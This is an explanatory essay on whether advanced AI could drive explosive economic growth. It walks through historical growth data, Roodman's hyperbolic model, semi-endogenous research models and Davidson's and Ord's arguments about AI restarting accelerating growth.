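# The explosive growth debate: could advanced AI make economic growth accelerate again?

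## What explosive growth means and how growth models work

In the explosive growth debate, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does today. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year. Some think machines that can do people's work could push that rate above 30%, while others expect AI to add a percentage point or less for decades. The two sides share most of their equations and data. They disagree partly because the data contain two growth records that suggest different futures.

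### Two growth records

Frontier GDP per person, meaning output per person in the most technologically advanced countries (in practice, usually the United States), has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) puts the American average at about 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024, which compounds to roughly an eighteenfold rise. Growth has rarely stayed far from that average for long, despite two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Many of these inventions also automated part of research itself, as the economist Charles Jones notes in a passage quoted in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), but the long-run rate stayed the same.

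The other record covers gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses a series that Davidson's colleague David Roodman assembled, which goes back to 10,000 BCE. The growth rate in that series rises tenfold, and then tenfold again.

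| Annual growth of GWP | When growth first passed it | Time for output to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | about 1400 | about 230 years |
| 3% | just after 1900 | about 23 years |

The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. Simply extrapolating this pattern gives a third, to 30%, within a few decades. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the steady growth of the industrial era looks like a recent anomaly over this longer span.

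Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so it has to be estimated. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so estimates of early GWP are mostly population estimates multiplied by a very low income. The demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many scholars use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Davidson thinks the errors are large enough that growth may have been flat from 5000 BCE to about 1600, with a single slow rise afterwards. That would badly weaken the case for a smooth acceleration over ten millennia, though growth was still far slower in the past than it is now.

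GWP and frontier GDP per person also measure different things. GWP is population times average income, so it rises when population grows or poor countries catch up with rich ones, and neither shows up in frontier GDP per person. Catch-up is why GWP growth kept rising until about 1960 while growth in US GDP per person stayed near 2%. But population and catch-up don't explain all of the acceleration, because growth in income per person also sped up in the United States, England and France over the longer run.

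### Explosive, exponential and hyperbolic

Davidson defines explosive growth as an increase in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At 30%, the world economy would double in under three years. For comparison, China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

GWP counts the value of goods as well as their number, so a better phone adds to growth just as an extra phone does. Davidson's plain-language companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the tenfold speed-up with familiar cases. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950; at ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, which went on sale in 1983, took ten hours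 to charge and allowed half an hour of talk. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, could continue at their present pace if enough other sectors sped up more than tenfold.

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant, however high that rate is, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself rises. Hyperbolic growth is a type of super-exponential growth that would reach infinity in a finite time if it continued.

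An economy that starts with an output of 1 and grows exponentially, doubling every 100 years, reaches an output of 1,024 after a thousand years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, output reaches 2 in year 100, 4 in year 150, 8 in year 175 and 16 midway through year 187. The intervals 100 + 50 + 25 + … add up to 200, so output doubles infinitely many times before year 200.

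A smooth curve through those points is Y = 200/(200 − t), where Y is output and t is the year. This is a hyperbola, hence the name. Its growth rate in year t is 1/(200 − t), which is 0.5% at the start, 1% in year 100 and 4% in year 175. The growth rate passes 30% just over three years before year 200. For most of the two centuries, someone living in this economy would see only that growth had risen slowly since their grandparents' time.

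No real economy can turn finite resources into infinite output. Robert Solow, who built the standard growth model in the 1950s, mocked theories in which output would pass "any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson replies that an equation can be accurate within a range and fail outside it, as Newton's mechanics does near the speed of light. He adds that physical limits would stop the process at some point, but that their existence doesn't show where that point is. In some models, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, so explosive growth in the 30% sense doesn't require infinite output.

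### What goes into a growth model

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes the standard growth model as a giant factory. Labour, capital (machines and buildings), human capital (skills) and technology go in, and output comes out. People consume most of the output and invest the rest.

Technology here means know-how, not the devices that embody it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of iron oxide. A century earlier, its only visual use was as a pigment, but by 1990 manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape to make video recordings. The material was the same, but the instructions for using it had improved. Economists added technology to their models in the 1950s, after finding that extra workers and machines could not account for the growth of the industrial era. They usually measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output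 that the amounts of capital and labour don't explain.

For each input the modeller has a choice. An input is inside the model ("endogenous") if an equation explains how it changes, and outside it ("exogenous") if the modeller takes its path from elsewhere, for instance by copying United Nations population projections. Capital is nearly always inside. Each year it grows by the share of output that people invest and shrinks by the share of existing machines that wear out:

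change in K = s × Y − δ × K

where K is capital, Y is output, s is the share invested and δ the share that wears out.

This already contains a feedback loop, since more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. On its own, the loop can't sustain growth, and Davidson uses laptops to explain why. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise world output. A second billion would help somewhat less. After ten billion, another billion would make hardly any difference, because a laptop needs someone to use it and the number of workers hasn't changed.

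A common textbook formula quantifies this: Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital (here, machines) and L is labour. If technology and labour stay fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines. But wear and tear grows in proportion to the number of machines. Suppose a country invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Once capital reaches four times annual output, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops.

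So in this kind of model, lasting growth has to come from something other than capital. Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, and in the long run output per person grows at that same rate. As Roodman observes, this builds steady growth into the model from the start. It also leaves the sources of invention unexplained. Most of the projections of world output to 2100 that Davidson examined treat technology this way. Because they assume steady technological progress, they aren't independent evidence that growth will remain steady.

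### Why ideas differ from machines

Romer's 1990 paper, which contributed to his 2018 Nobel Prize, brought technology inside the model. His argument rests on the difference between objects, which are rival, and ideas, which are nonrival. While one firm is using a machine or an hour of an engineer's time, no other firm can use it, but once a design exists, any number of factories can work from it at once.

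Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To double production, it only needs a second factory and another 100 workers, because the drive is already designed. If the firm had also doubled the design effort to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, it would make twice as many drives, each with 50% more storage. Doubling every input would therefore triple the total storage produced.

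Economists say production has increasing returns when doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. An economy produces F(A, X) from ideas A and rival inputs X, such as factories and workers. Copying every factory and its workforce doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X). If better ideas raise output, doubling ideas as well makes F(2A, 2X) greater than 2 × F(A, X).

In *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) explains that output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, which doesn't have to be divided among the population. One more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could do so for any number of workers. Patents restrict the use of ideas, and people sometimes forget them, as happened with Roman concrete. Jones treats these as important complications that don't change the basic point.

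### The loop from ideas to people and back

Increasing returns make growth speed up only if the inputs are accumulable, meaning that they grow when output does. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of output in them. Labour was accumulable for as long as food was scarce and a bigger harvest meant that more children survived. Technology also grows with output, but indirectly, because more output supports more people and more people have more ideas. Those ideas raise output further, and the loop repeats. Davidson illustrates it with a population that doubles whenever it has had 100 new ideas. The small original population might take 3,000 years to have its first 100 ideas, the doubled population 1,000 years to have the next 100, and the population after that 300 years.

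Roodman works through the arithmetic with an economy that starts with one unit of every input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input, so each doubles. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, which brings output to 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to invest. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. One more round takes the inputs to 42 and output to 1,764. If technology had stayed at its starting level, output would have doubled every generation, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

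A one-line model shows when growth slows and when it accelerates. Let output be Y = K^α, where K is all the accumulable inputs combined, and let a fixed share s of output go into making more K. Then K grows at the percentage rate s × K^(α − 1). If α is below 1, that rate falls as the economy gets bigger, as happened with the laptops. If α is above 1, the rate rises with size and growth is hyperbolic. The rate stays constant only if α is exactly 1. This helps explain a conclusion in Roodman (2026), the technical paper behind his essay, that theory accounts for accelerating growth more easily than for constant growth.

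Two things could keep growth in a real economy from accelerating. The first is land, which doesn't increase with output. If land accounts for three-tenths of production, for example, doubling labour and capital on the same land multiplies output by about 1.6 instead of 2. Doubling technology as well brings the total to about 3.2, so returns to the inputs that can accumulate (labour, capital and technology) are still increasing. The second is the difficulty of finding new ideas. If each one is much harder to find than the last, even a fast-growing population may not find them quickly enough for growth to speed up.

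Davidson cites a test that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 as evidence on whether the loop really operated. Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. A perfect match would occur by chance one time in 120, so the result is suggestive, but five cases are few and there are other explanations. For example, Eurasia seems to have begun with better plants and animals to domesticate. Romer also did not equate people with ideas. In his model, growth depends on the stock of trained people, and a large population is not enough.

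In rich countries, the link between output and population growth broke around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson, Trammell and Korinek, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and the research group Epoch AI have all described ways that AI able to replace human workers could restore the feedback loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems much as it once used it to feed more people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also considers an acceleration "distinctly possible", but he and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), expect it to come slowly, because output would still depend on the essential tasks that machines had not yet taken over. These researchers disagree mainly about how much of the world's work machines must take over before growth speeds up sharply, and how long that would take.

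## Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that gave a date for infinite world population: Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to population estimates for the previous two thousand years, using this equation:

dy/dt = s × y^(1 + B)

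Here y is population, dy/dt is the number of people added per year, and s and B are constants that the three chose to match the data. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s × y^B, so B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on population size. If B is 0, the growth rate is the same at every size, which is exponential growth. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with population, which is hyperbolic growth. For example, doubling the population doubles its growth rate if B is 1, but the population has to quadruple to double its growth rate if B is 0.5.

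Roodman (2020) explains the reasoning behind the equation in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Two groups that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% taken together, so exponential growth doesn't require them to affect each other. But people compete for land and copy each other's inventions, so the growth rate can depend on the size of the whole population, and B can differ from 0.

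Von Foerster and his colleagues found a B of almost exactly 1. Their curve puts world population at 179 billion divided by T^0.99, where T is the number of years left until late 2026. This formula is easy to compare with the population series Roodman later used.

| Year | Doomsday equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
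| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |

For three decades the actual population was slightly above the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), says the curve stopped being accurate in about 1993. The population was about 8.3 billion a month before the predicted doomsday, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

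The exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster didn't believe in the doomsday and expected some form of control to keep population within bounds. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the equation didn't account for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation is an awkward precedent for later models of this type because its curve fitted two thousand years of history and the next thirty years, but was useless within another thirty.

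### Kremer's explanation

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the equation an economic basis. He combined two assumptions: more people produce more ideas, which everyone can use, and population rises until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology then raises population instead of income, and population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, which means a B of about 1. Kremer assembled population figures from one million BCE to 1990. Roodman reports that Kremer's fit to the years through 1960, just before world birth rates began to fall, gave a B of 1.22 (standard error 0.11). Another of Kremer's fits gave 1.03. His comparison of the five isolated regions supports the same mechanism without relying on world totals.

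Kremer estimated B from the growth rate between each date and the next, and treated whatever the equation didn't explain as a random error. Roodman objects that this handles luck inconsistently. In an accelerating economy, a lucky century leaves more people and more output, so the following century grows faster too. Shocks therefore compound far more over a gap of a thousand years than over a gap of ten, and a single error added at the end of each gap doesn't capture that.

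### Adding losses and luck

Roodman switched from population to GWP, because he considers output a better guide to how much a society can innovate. He kept the 1960 equation and added a term for losses:

dY/dt = s × Y^(1 + B) + δ × Y

Y is GWP. The new constant δ is normally negative and stands for wear and tear, including forgotten knowledge. Because of this loss, an economy below a threshold size shrinks, while one above it grows and eventually explodes. In Roodman's preferred fit, the loss rate is around 0.003% a year, too small to distinguish from zero. He thinks a rate this low could make sense if the stock that matters in the long run is ideas, which last much longer than buildings.

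Next he added random shocks:

dY = (s × Y^(1 + B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1 + B)) dW

The symbol dW is one tiny step of a random walk in continuous time, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because the steps are infinitely small, the same equation can describe a week or a millennium, and early shocks affect later growth. For example, the wheel might be invented a thousand years early in one simulated history and never in another.

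The expression under the square root ties the shocks to the two growth terms. Roodman chose it because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misrepresent how random history has been. It also makes percentage shocks larger as the economy grows. At the 2019 level of output, the preferred fit implies a standard deviation of about ten percentage points in annual growth, but growth in Roodman's data stayed between 2.9% and 4.3% every year from 2011 to 2019.

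The solution tracks X = Y^(−B) instead of Y. For the hyperbola Y = 200/(200 − t), B is 1 and X is (200 − t)/200, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. Output becomes infinite when X reaches 0. With shocks, X fluctuates as it falls. The mathematician William Feller worked out the behaviour of this kind of process in 1951, and financial economists later used it to model interest rates. An exact formula gives the probability of each value of X at any later date, including the probability that X has already reached 0.

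That formula lets Roodman fit the model by maximum likelihood. For any choice of s, B, δ and σ, he can calculate the probability of each GWP figure given the previous one, starting with the 5000 BCE figure given the one for 10,000 BCE and ending with the 2019 figure. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the best fit is the set of four values that maximizes it. The dates don't need to be evenly spaced. When Roodman tested the method on simulated histories with a known B of 0.55, its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for an approach like Kremer's.

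### How good are the ancient figures?

Roodman's population figures up to 1400 come from McEvedy and Jones. Most of his income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put subsistence at $400 a year per person in 1990 dollars. The series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people at $400 each, which gives a world output of $1.6 billion.

The preferred series has 36 data points, 21 of them from before 1500. Roodman had no income estimate for 18 of those 21, so he assumed that income rose and fell with population. That assumption is wrong for periods when the two moved in opposite directions. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. In Roodman's series, however, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

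Scholars' estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate because, as Roodman explains, authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures for decades. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, finds that Maddison also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. A climate-modelling database that Roodman consulted puts the uncertainty at plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. Roodman uses these ranges to give the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

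He also tests what happens if the old figures are all too low or all too high. Multiplying the 10,000 BCE figure by about 2.7, and later figures by steadily less, raises B to 0.62 and brings the median explosion year forward from 2047 to 2043. Dividing by the same amounts lowers B to 0.49 and moves the year to 2050. Such errors therefore hardly change the date. But the test adjusts the figures smoothly over time, so it can't show what would happen if growth had been flat for thousands of years and then jumped.

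Roodman also replaced his series with DeLong's (1998). DeLong had estimated early incomes from population growth and added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for new and better goods. When both series end in 2000, the switch lowers B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moves the median explosion year from 2031 to 2022.

### What the fit implies

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the record. Two start in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one version uses annual figures after 1950 and the other uses roughly one figure per decade.

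| Start of series | Figures after 1950 | B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | annual | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| 10,000 BCE | annual | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. Using one figure per decade avoids booms and recessions. These temporary departures from trend could make growth look less dependent on the size of the economy than it is. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second choice alone brings the explosion forward by 26 years.

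From the 2019 level of output, the preferred fit gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that GWP never explodes. This figure assumes the model is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10^69. The version that starts in 1 million BCE gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off, though it did, which shows how little such probabilities can mean. Roodman suggests that the take-off may have been a fluke, and that only the descendants of a lucky species are around to calculate the odds. His other explanation is that the model is substantially incomplete, which he says it surely is.

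Without shocks or losses, the model's growth rate is s × Y^B, where Y is GWP in billions of dollars, and output becomes infinite after 1/(B × growth rate) years. The first fit in the table has s = 0.000149 and B = 0.518, and GWP in 2019 was about 73,600 billion dollars. Since 73,600^0.518 is about 332, the model implies growth of 4.9% a year in 2019. Output would then become infinite 1/(0.518 × 0.049), or about 39, years after 2019, which is close to the published median of 2060.

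The constants in Roodman's preferred fit imply growth of about 7% in 2019, but actual growth was 2.9%. If growth is 2.9% and B is 0.55, the same formula implies that output becomes infinite around 2080 instead of 2047. The 2047 date therefore depends partly on a growth rate higher than the world economy's when Roodman made the estimate. His trend line also has gross world product reaching $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times its 2019 level, whereas steady growth of 3% would give about $125 trillion. Roodman posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 with its 2020 date and estimates unchanged.

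### Where history departs from the curve

To look for these departures, Roodman took each date from 1600 on, fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated thousands of paths forward and checked where actual output fell among them. GWP in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those simulations included the early industrial revolution. Since 1960, GWP has been low relative to the simulations, growing more slowly and steadily than earlier history would suggest. Falling birth rates explain a large part of this.

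High and low results come in runs, whereas the model implies they should come in random order. A statistical test on the preferred fit rejects randomness (p = 0.007). Roodman also tried the model on income per person, for the world and for France, which he uses to represent the technological frontier, but it failed badly. The typical simulated path starting from 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE, because a single equation can't produce thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by two centuries of rapid growth.

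These misses matter because the agricultural and industrial revolutions could have been jumps between periods of fairly steady growth, rather than parts of one long acceleration. They look like ripples on a straight line when a graph spaces dates by the logarithm of the years left until 2047. In a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that figures from before about 1500 are too unreliable to distinguish a long, smooth acceleration from a single transition around the industrial revolution. Roodman shows that his model fits the data much better than plain exponential growth, but a model with one or two jumps would also fit better than exponential growth.

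The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of the jump theory in 2000. He described two million years of output as a sum of exponential processes, each with its own constant growth rate. A fast-growing process can start too small to notice. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every thousand years, while a new one of size 1 doubles every 20. At first, total output grows by less than 0.1% a year. After 200 years, the new economy is almost as large as the old one, and total output grows by about 1.7% a year. After 400 years, the rate is close to 3.5% and stays there. Someone who saw only the first 300 years might fit a hyperbola to the data and wrongly predict that output would become infinite by a specific date.

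Under this reading, growth should be steady between jumps, as it has been since 1900, and the size of the economy doesn't determine when the next jump comes. This view can still imply much faster growth. Hanson noticed that each new period had been much faster than the last, and suggested that in the next one output would double in a matter of days. But if there was only ever one jump, the long record gives little reason to expect another.

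The evidence since 1700 favours jumps in growth, or at least a less smooth path than Roodman's curve. Growth rose faster in the nineteenth century than his model predicts, then stopped rising when the model predicts it should have kept rising. The evidence from before 1500 is too weak to settle what happened then.

### What to make of infinity

Roodman accepts that output can't become infinite, and names three things his equations leave out. Because they use calculus, the equations treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly, while real inventions take time to adopt. That approximation may be fine when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. Even with delays, an economy could still become enormous. The equations also fix the share of output that people invest, however much their circumstances change. And they ignore the limited flow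 of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

To explore the last of these, he simulated an economy with technology, capital, population and skills, all of which grow out of output. The simulation is very sensitive to its starting conditions. In one run, the economy barely changes for a long time and then explodes around 1800. In another, which starts with 0.3% less technology, capital and skill, it never escapes poverty.

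Roodman then added natural resources that slowly replenish themselves but are used up by production. At first the extra resources speed up growth, and the explosion comes about a thousand years sooner. Soaring output then depletes the resources faster than they can recover, and output falls to almost nothing. Roodman chose the numbers for illustration and hopes the scenario is unrealistic, since people would presumably respond to the damage. But the run shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without ending in infinite output, so the common objection that infinite output is impossible doesn't rule out every model in which growth accelerates.

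Roodman's fitted equation does not represent AI, but he considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion if the long-run pattern continues. He takes the infinities mainly as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. GWP might shoot up, collapse, or do one after the other, and he thinks economists have paid too much attention to the case of constant growth.

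## Why growth stopped accelerating and how AI could restart it

Roodman's equation has a single variable, so it can't show which part of the feedback loop failed when growth levelled off in the twentieth century. Identifying that part requires a model with separate variables for people, machines and technology.

### Ideas get harder to find

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of research that many economists still use. In its simplest form,

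change in A = c × L × A^φ

where A is technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The returns-to-research parameter, φ, describes how existing technology affects further progress. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers φ. But they can also use new technology in their work, as they do with the internet, and that raises it.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, c × L / A^(1 − φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays steady only if L rises as fast as A^(1 − φ). When the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1 − φ). Economists call this a semi-endogenous model because it includes research but takes as given the growth of the population that supplies the researchers.

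Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the parameter in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Roodman reports that their figures for the whole US economy from 1930 to 2015 put 1 − φ at about 3.1, which makes φ about −2.1. At that value, raising TFP by 1% a year requires the number of researchers to grow by 3.1% a year, doubling about every 22 years. Once technology has doubled, keeping up the same pace takes eight to nine times as many researchers.

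Rich countries have managed this partly through population growth and partly by spending a larger share of their income on research. That share can't rise forever, and population growth is slowing. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. If the number of researchers grew by 0.7% a year, technology would eventually improve by only 0.2% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, TFP growth of 1% a year would halve in about 32 years and fall to a quarter of its starting rate in about a century. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that the recent steady growth was ultimately a product of population growth. Without a breakthrough in AI, he mostly expects growth to slow.

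Some other mechanism could be keeping growth steady. Many older models get steady growth by setting φ to exactly 1, so that the two effects on research cancel out. Davidson compares this to giving one tennis player a broken arm and the opponent a broken leg, then expecting an even match. Pietro Peretto's 2020 model doesn't rely on such a coincidence, because new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, at just the rate that holds growth constant. But it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson puts the chance that some mechanism will keep growth exponential until 2100 at about 20%.

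### When more output stopped bringing more people

From about 1880, birth rates in Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States fell while incomes rose. This change, called the demographic transition, later spread to most of the world. The global average fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

Economists disagree about why people started having fewer children. Oded Galor argues that better technology made skills more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. In a 2001 model by Jones, families have fewer children simply because they are richer. Either way, extra output no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop. The population kept growing, but for other reasons, such as falling death rates.

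Machines and technology remained part of the feedback loop. Whether they could keep growth accelerating without people in that loop depends on how much they contribute to output and how fast ideas get harder to find.

### One condition for the stop and the restart

Let output be Y = A × X^α, where X stands for all the accumulable inputs other than technology and α is their combined exponent. People invest a fixed share of output in more X and spend another fixed share on research, so that

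change in A = r × A^φ × Y

where r is a constant. Suppose output has been growing at a steady rate g. X then grows at g too. Research spending also grows at g, which lets technology grow at g/(1 − φ). Together these inputs make output grow at g × (α + 1/(1 − φ)). If the bracket equals 1, growth continues at g. If it is more than 1, the inputs produce more growth than it took to sustain them, and growth accelerates. If it is less than 1, growth fades unless something outside the loop keeps it going. The condition for acceleration is therefore

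α + 1/(1 − φ) > 1

This is a simple case of a condition in Roodman, who also supplies the numbers. Bloom and his colleagues divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate the number of researchers. Here the input to research is output itself, so Roodman adjusts the spending for consumer prices instead and gets a φ of about −3, which makes the second term 0.25. For illustration, he gives machines, people and skills exponents of 0.3 each and leaves the remaining 0.1 to natural resources, which don't accumulate. The table is a new calculation that combines those exponents with his φ.

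| Period | Inputs that grow with output | α | α + 1/(1 − φ) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | machines, skills, people | 0.9 | 1.15 | accelerates |
| Since about 1880 | machines, skills | 0.6 | 0.85 | doesn't accelerate |
| With AI workers | machines, skills, AI workers | 0.9 | 1.15 | accelerates |

In the middle row, population growth still contributes from outside the loop. With these numbers, output growth settles at twice the rate of population growth, so if the population grew by 1% a year, output would grow by 2%, or about 1% per person. If the population stopped growing, output would eventually stop growing too.

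A sum above 1 doesn't mean growth will soon be explosive. If growth started at 3% and followed the long-run path implied by a sum of 1.15, it would take about 230 years to reach 30%. AI workers could make the early acceleration much faster, since factories can build computers faster than families can raise children. But this depends on how much AI workers cost to build, which the condition leaves out.

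### Did research simply get harder?

Growth may have stopped accelerating because research ran into steeper diminishing returns in the twentieth century, and the fall in birth rates may have been a coincidence. If so, AI workers might make little difference. Davidson replies that, in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the diminishing returns that Bloom and his colleagues measured, if more output had still led to more people. In the same models, the demographic transition ends the acceleration even when diminishing returns are much milder.

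The condition above mostly supports him. Growth accelerates for any φ above −9 if the feedback loop includes population, but only for φ above −1.5 if it doesn't. Between those values, the demographic transition determines whether growth accelerates, and Roodman's estimate of −3 is well inside that range.

A milder φ is a problem for Davidson's explanation, though. Roodman used −0.5 in his simulations of early history, in line with earlier work by Jones. At that value the sum without people is about 1.27, so growth should have kept accelerating after 1880. For Davidson's explanation to hold, research must also have become harder, or skills must contribute less than the table assumes. The second is plausible because skills belong to people, who have limited time to learn. If skills can't accumulate without more people, the sum falls to 0.97, just too low for acceleration.

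Davidson accepts that it remains uncertain why growth stopped accelerating. He adds that the rival explanation wouldn't rule out growth accelerating again, because returns to research could improve again.

### Davidson's case for a restart

Davidson begins with an extreme example in which Google announces robots that can do any human task for less money. Investing output in such robots would restore the old loop, with AI workers in place of people. If that loop drove the acceleration before 1880, it should make growth accelerate again.

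This argument relies on a disputed account of ancient history, but Davidson has another that doesn't. He takes models that economists built to explain steady modern growth and lets machines replace workers. In the simplest case, machines do everything and output is Y = A × K, where K is the number of machines. Growth is then s × A − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of machines that wears out. If a machine produces output worth its own cost every year, people invest 35% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 30% a year. If a machine instead takes four years to produce output worth its cost, growth is under 4%. In either case, growth would keep rising as better technology raised A.

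Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. They are less sure that automating research alone would do so. A 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones shows why it might not. In the model, machines do all the research but production still needs people, and growth slows over time if φ is below zero. Davidson's main answer is that automated researchers could work out how to automate production too.

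His remaining argument is that growth has risen enormously before and economists don't agree on why, so 120 steady years are too few to rule out another rise. He also built a variant of Roodman's model that starts from today's actual growth rate. Its median date for growth above 30% is 2082, about 40 years later than in the original. The 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, which is too wide to justify either dismissing explosive growth or expecting it.

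In 2021 Davidson gave a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century. Given such AI, he put the chance of explosive growth at more than one third. He didn't go higher because regulation, the supply of materials or slow physical experiments might hold growth back. Multiplying the two gives his overall figure of more than 10%. These are lower bounds, and an outline of his report's appendices gives his estimate as about 30%. The economists in a survey he examined were far more sceptical. Every one thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, though the survey didn't ask them to consider advanced AI.

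The first of Davidson's probabilities is out of date, because the forecasts behind it predate the AI systems of the past few years. Those forecasts also varied widely. In one survey, AI practitioners put the chance of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60% on average, depending on the wording. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra put the chance of human-level AI by the same date at about 70%, while his own earlier estimate, based on comparable past developments, was about 15%. Davidson's other probability, that such AI would cause explosive growth, doesn't depend on when it arrives.

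### AI that speeds up AI research

AI might start to accelerate its own development long before it can replace every worker. Diminishing returns also seem milder in computing than in the economy as a whole. Davidson cites φ estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, compared with −2.1 for the whole economy.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how Jones's equation changes when AI systems do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing power. The quantity of AI labour is then C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

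change in A = c × C^λ × A^(λ + φ)

where λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With computing power fixed, efficiency grows hyperbolically if λ + φ is above 1. That is impossible at the economy-wide φ of −2.1, but at 0.85 it only requires λ to be above 0.15.

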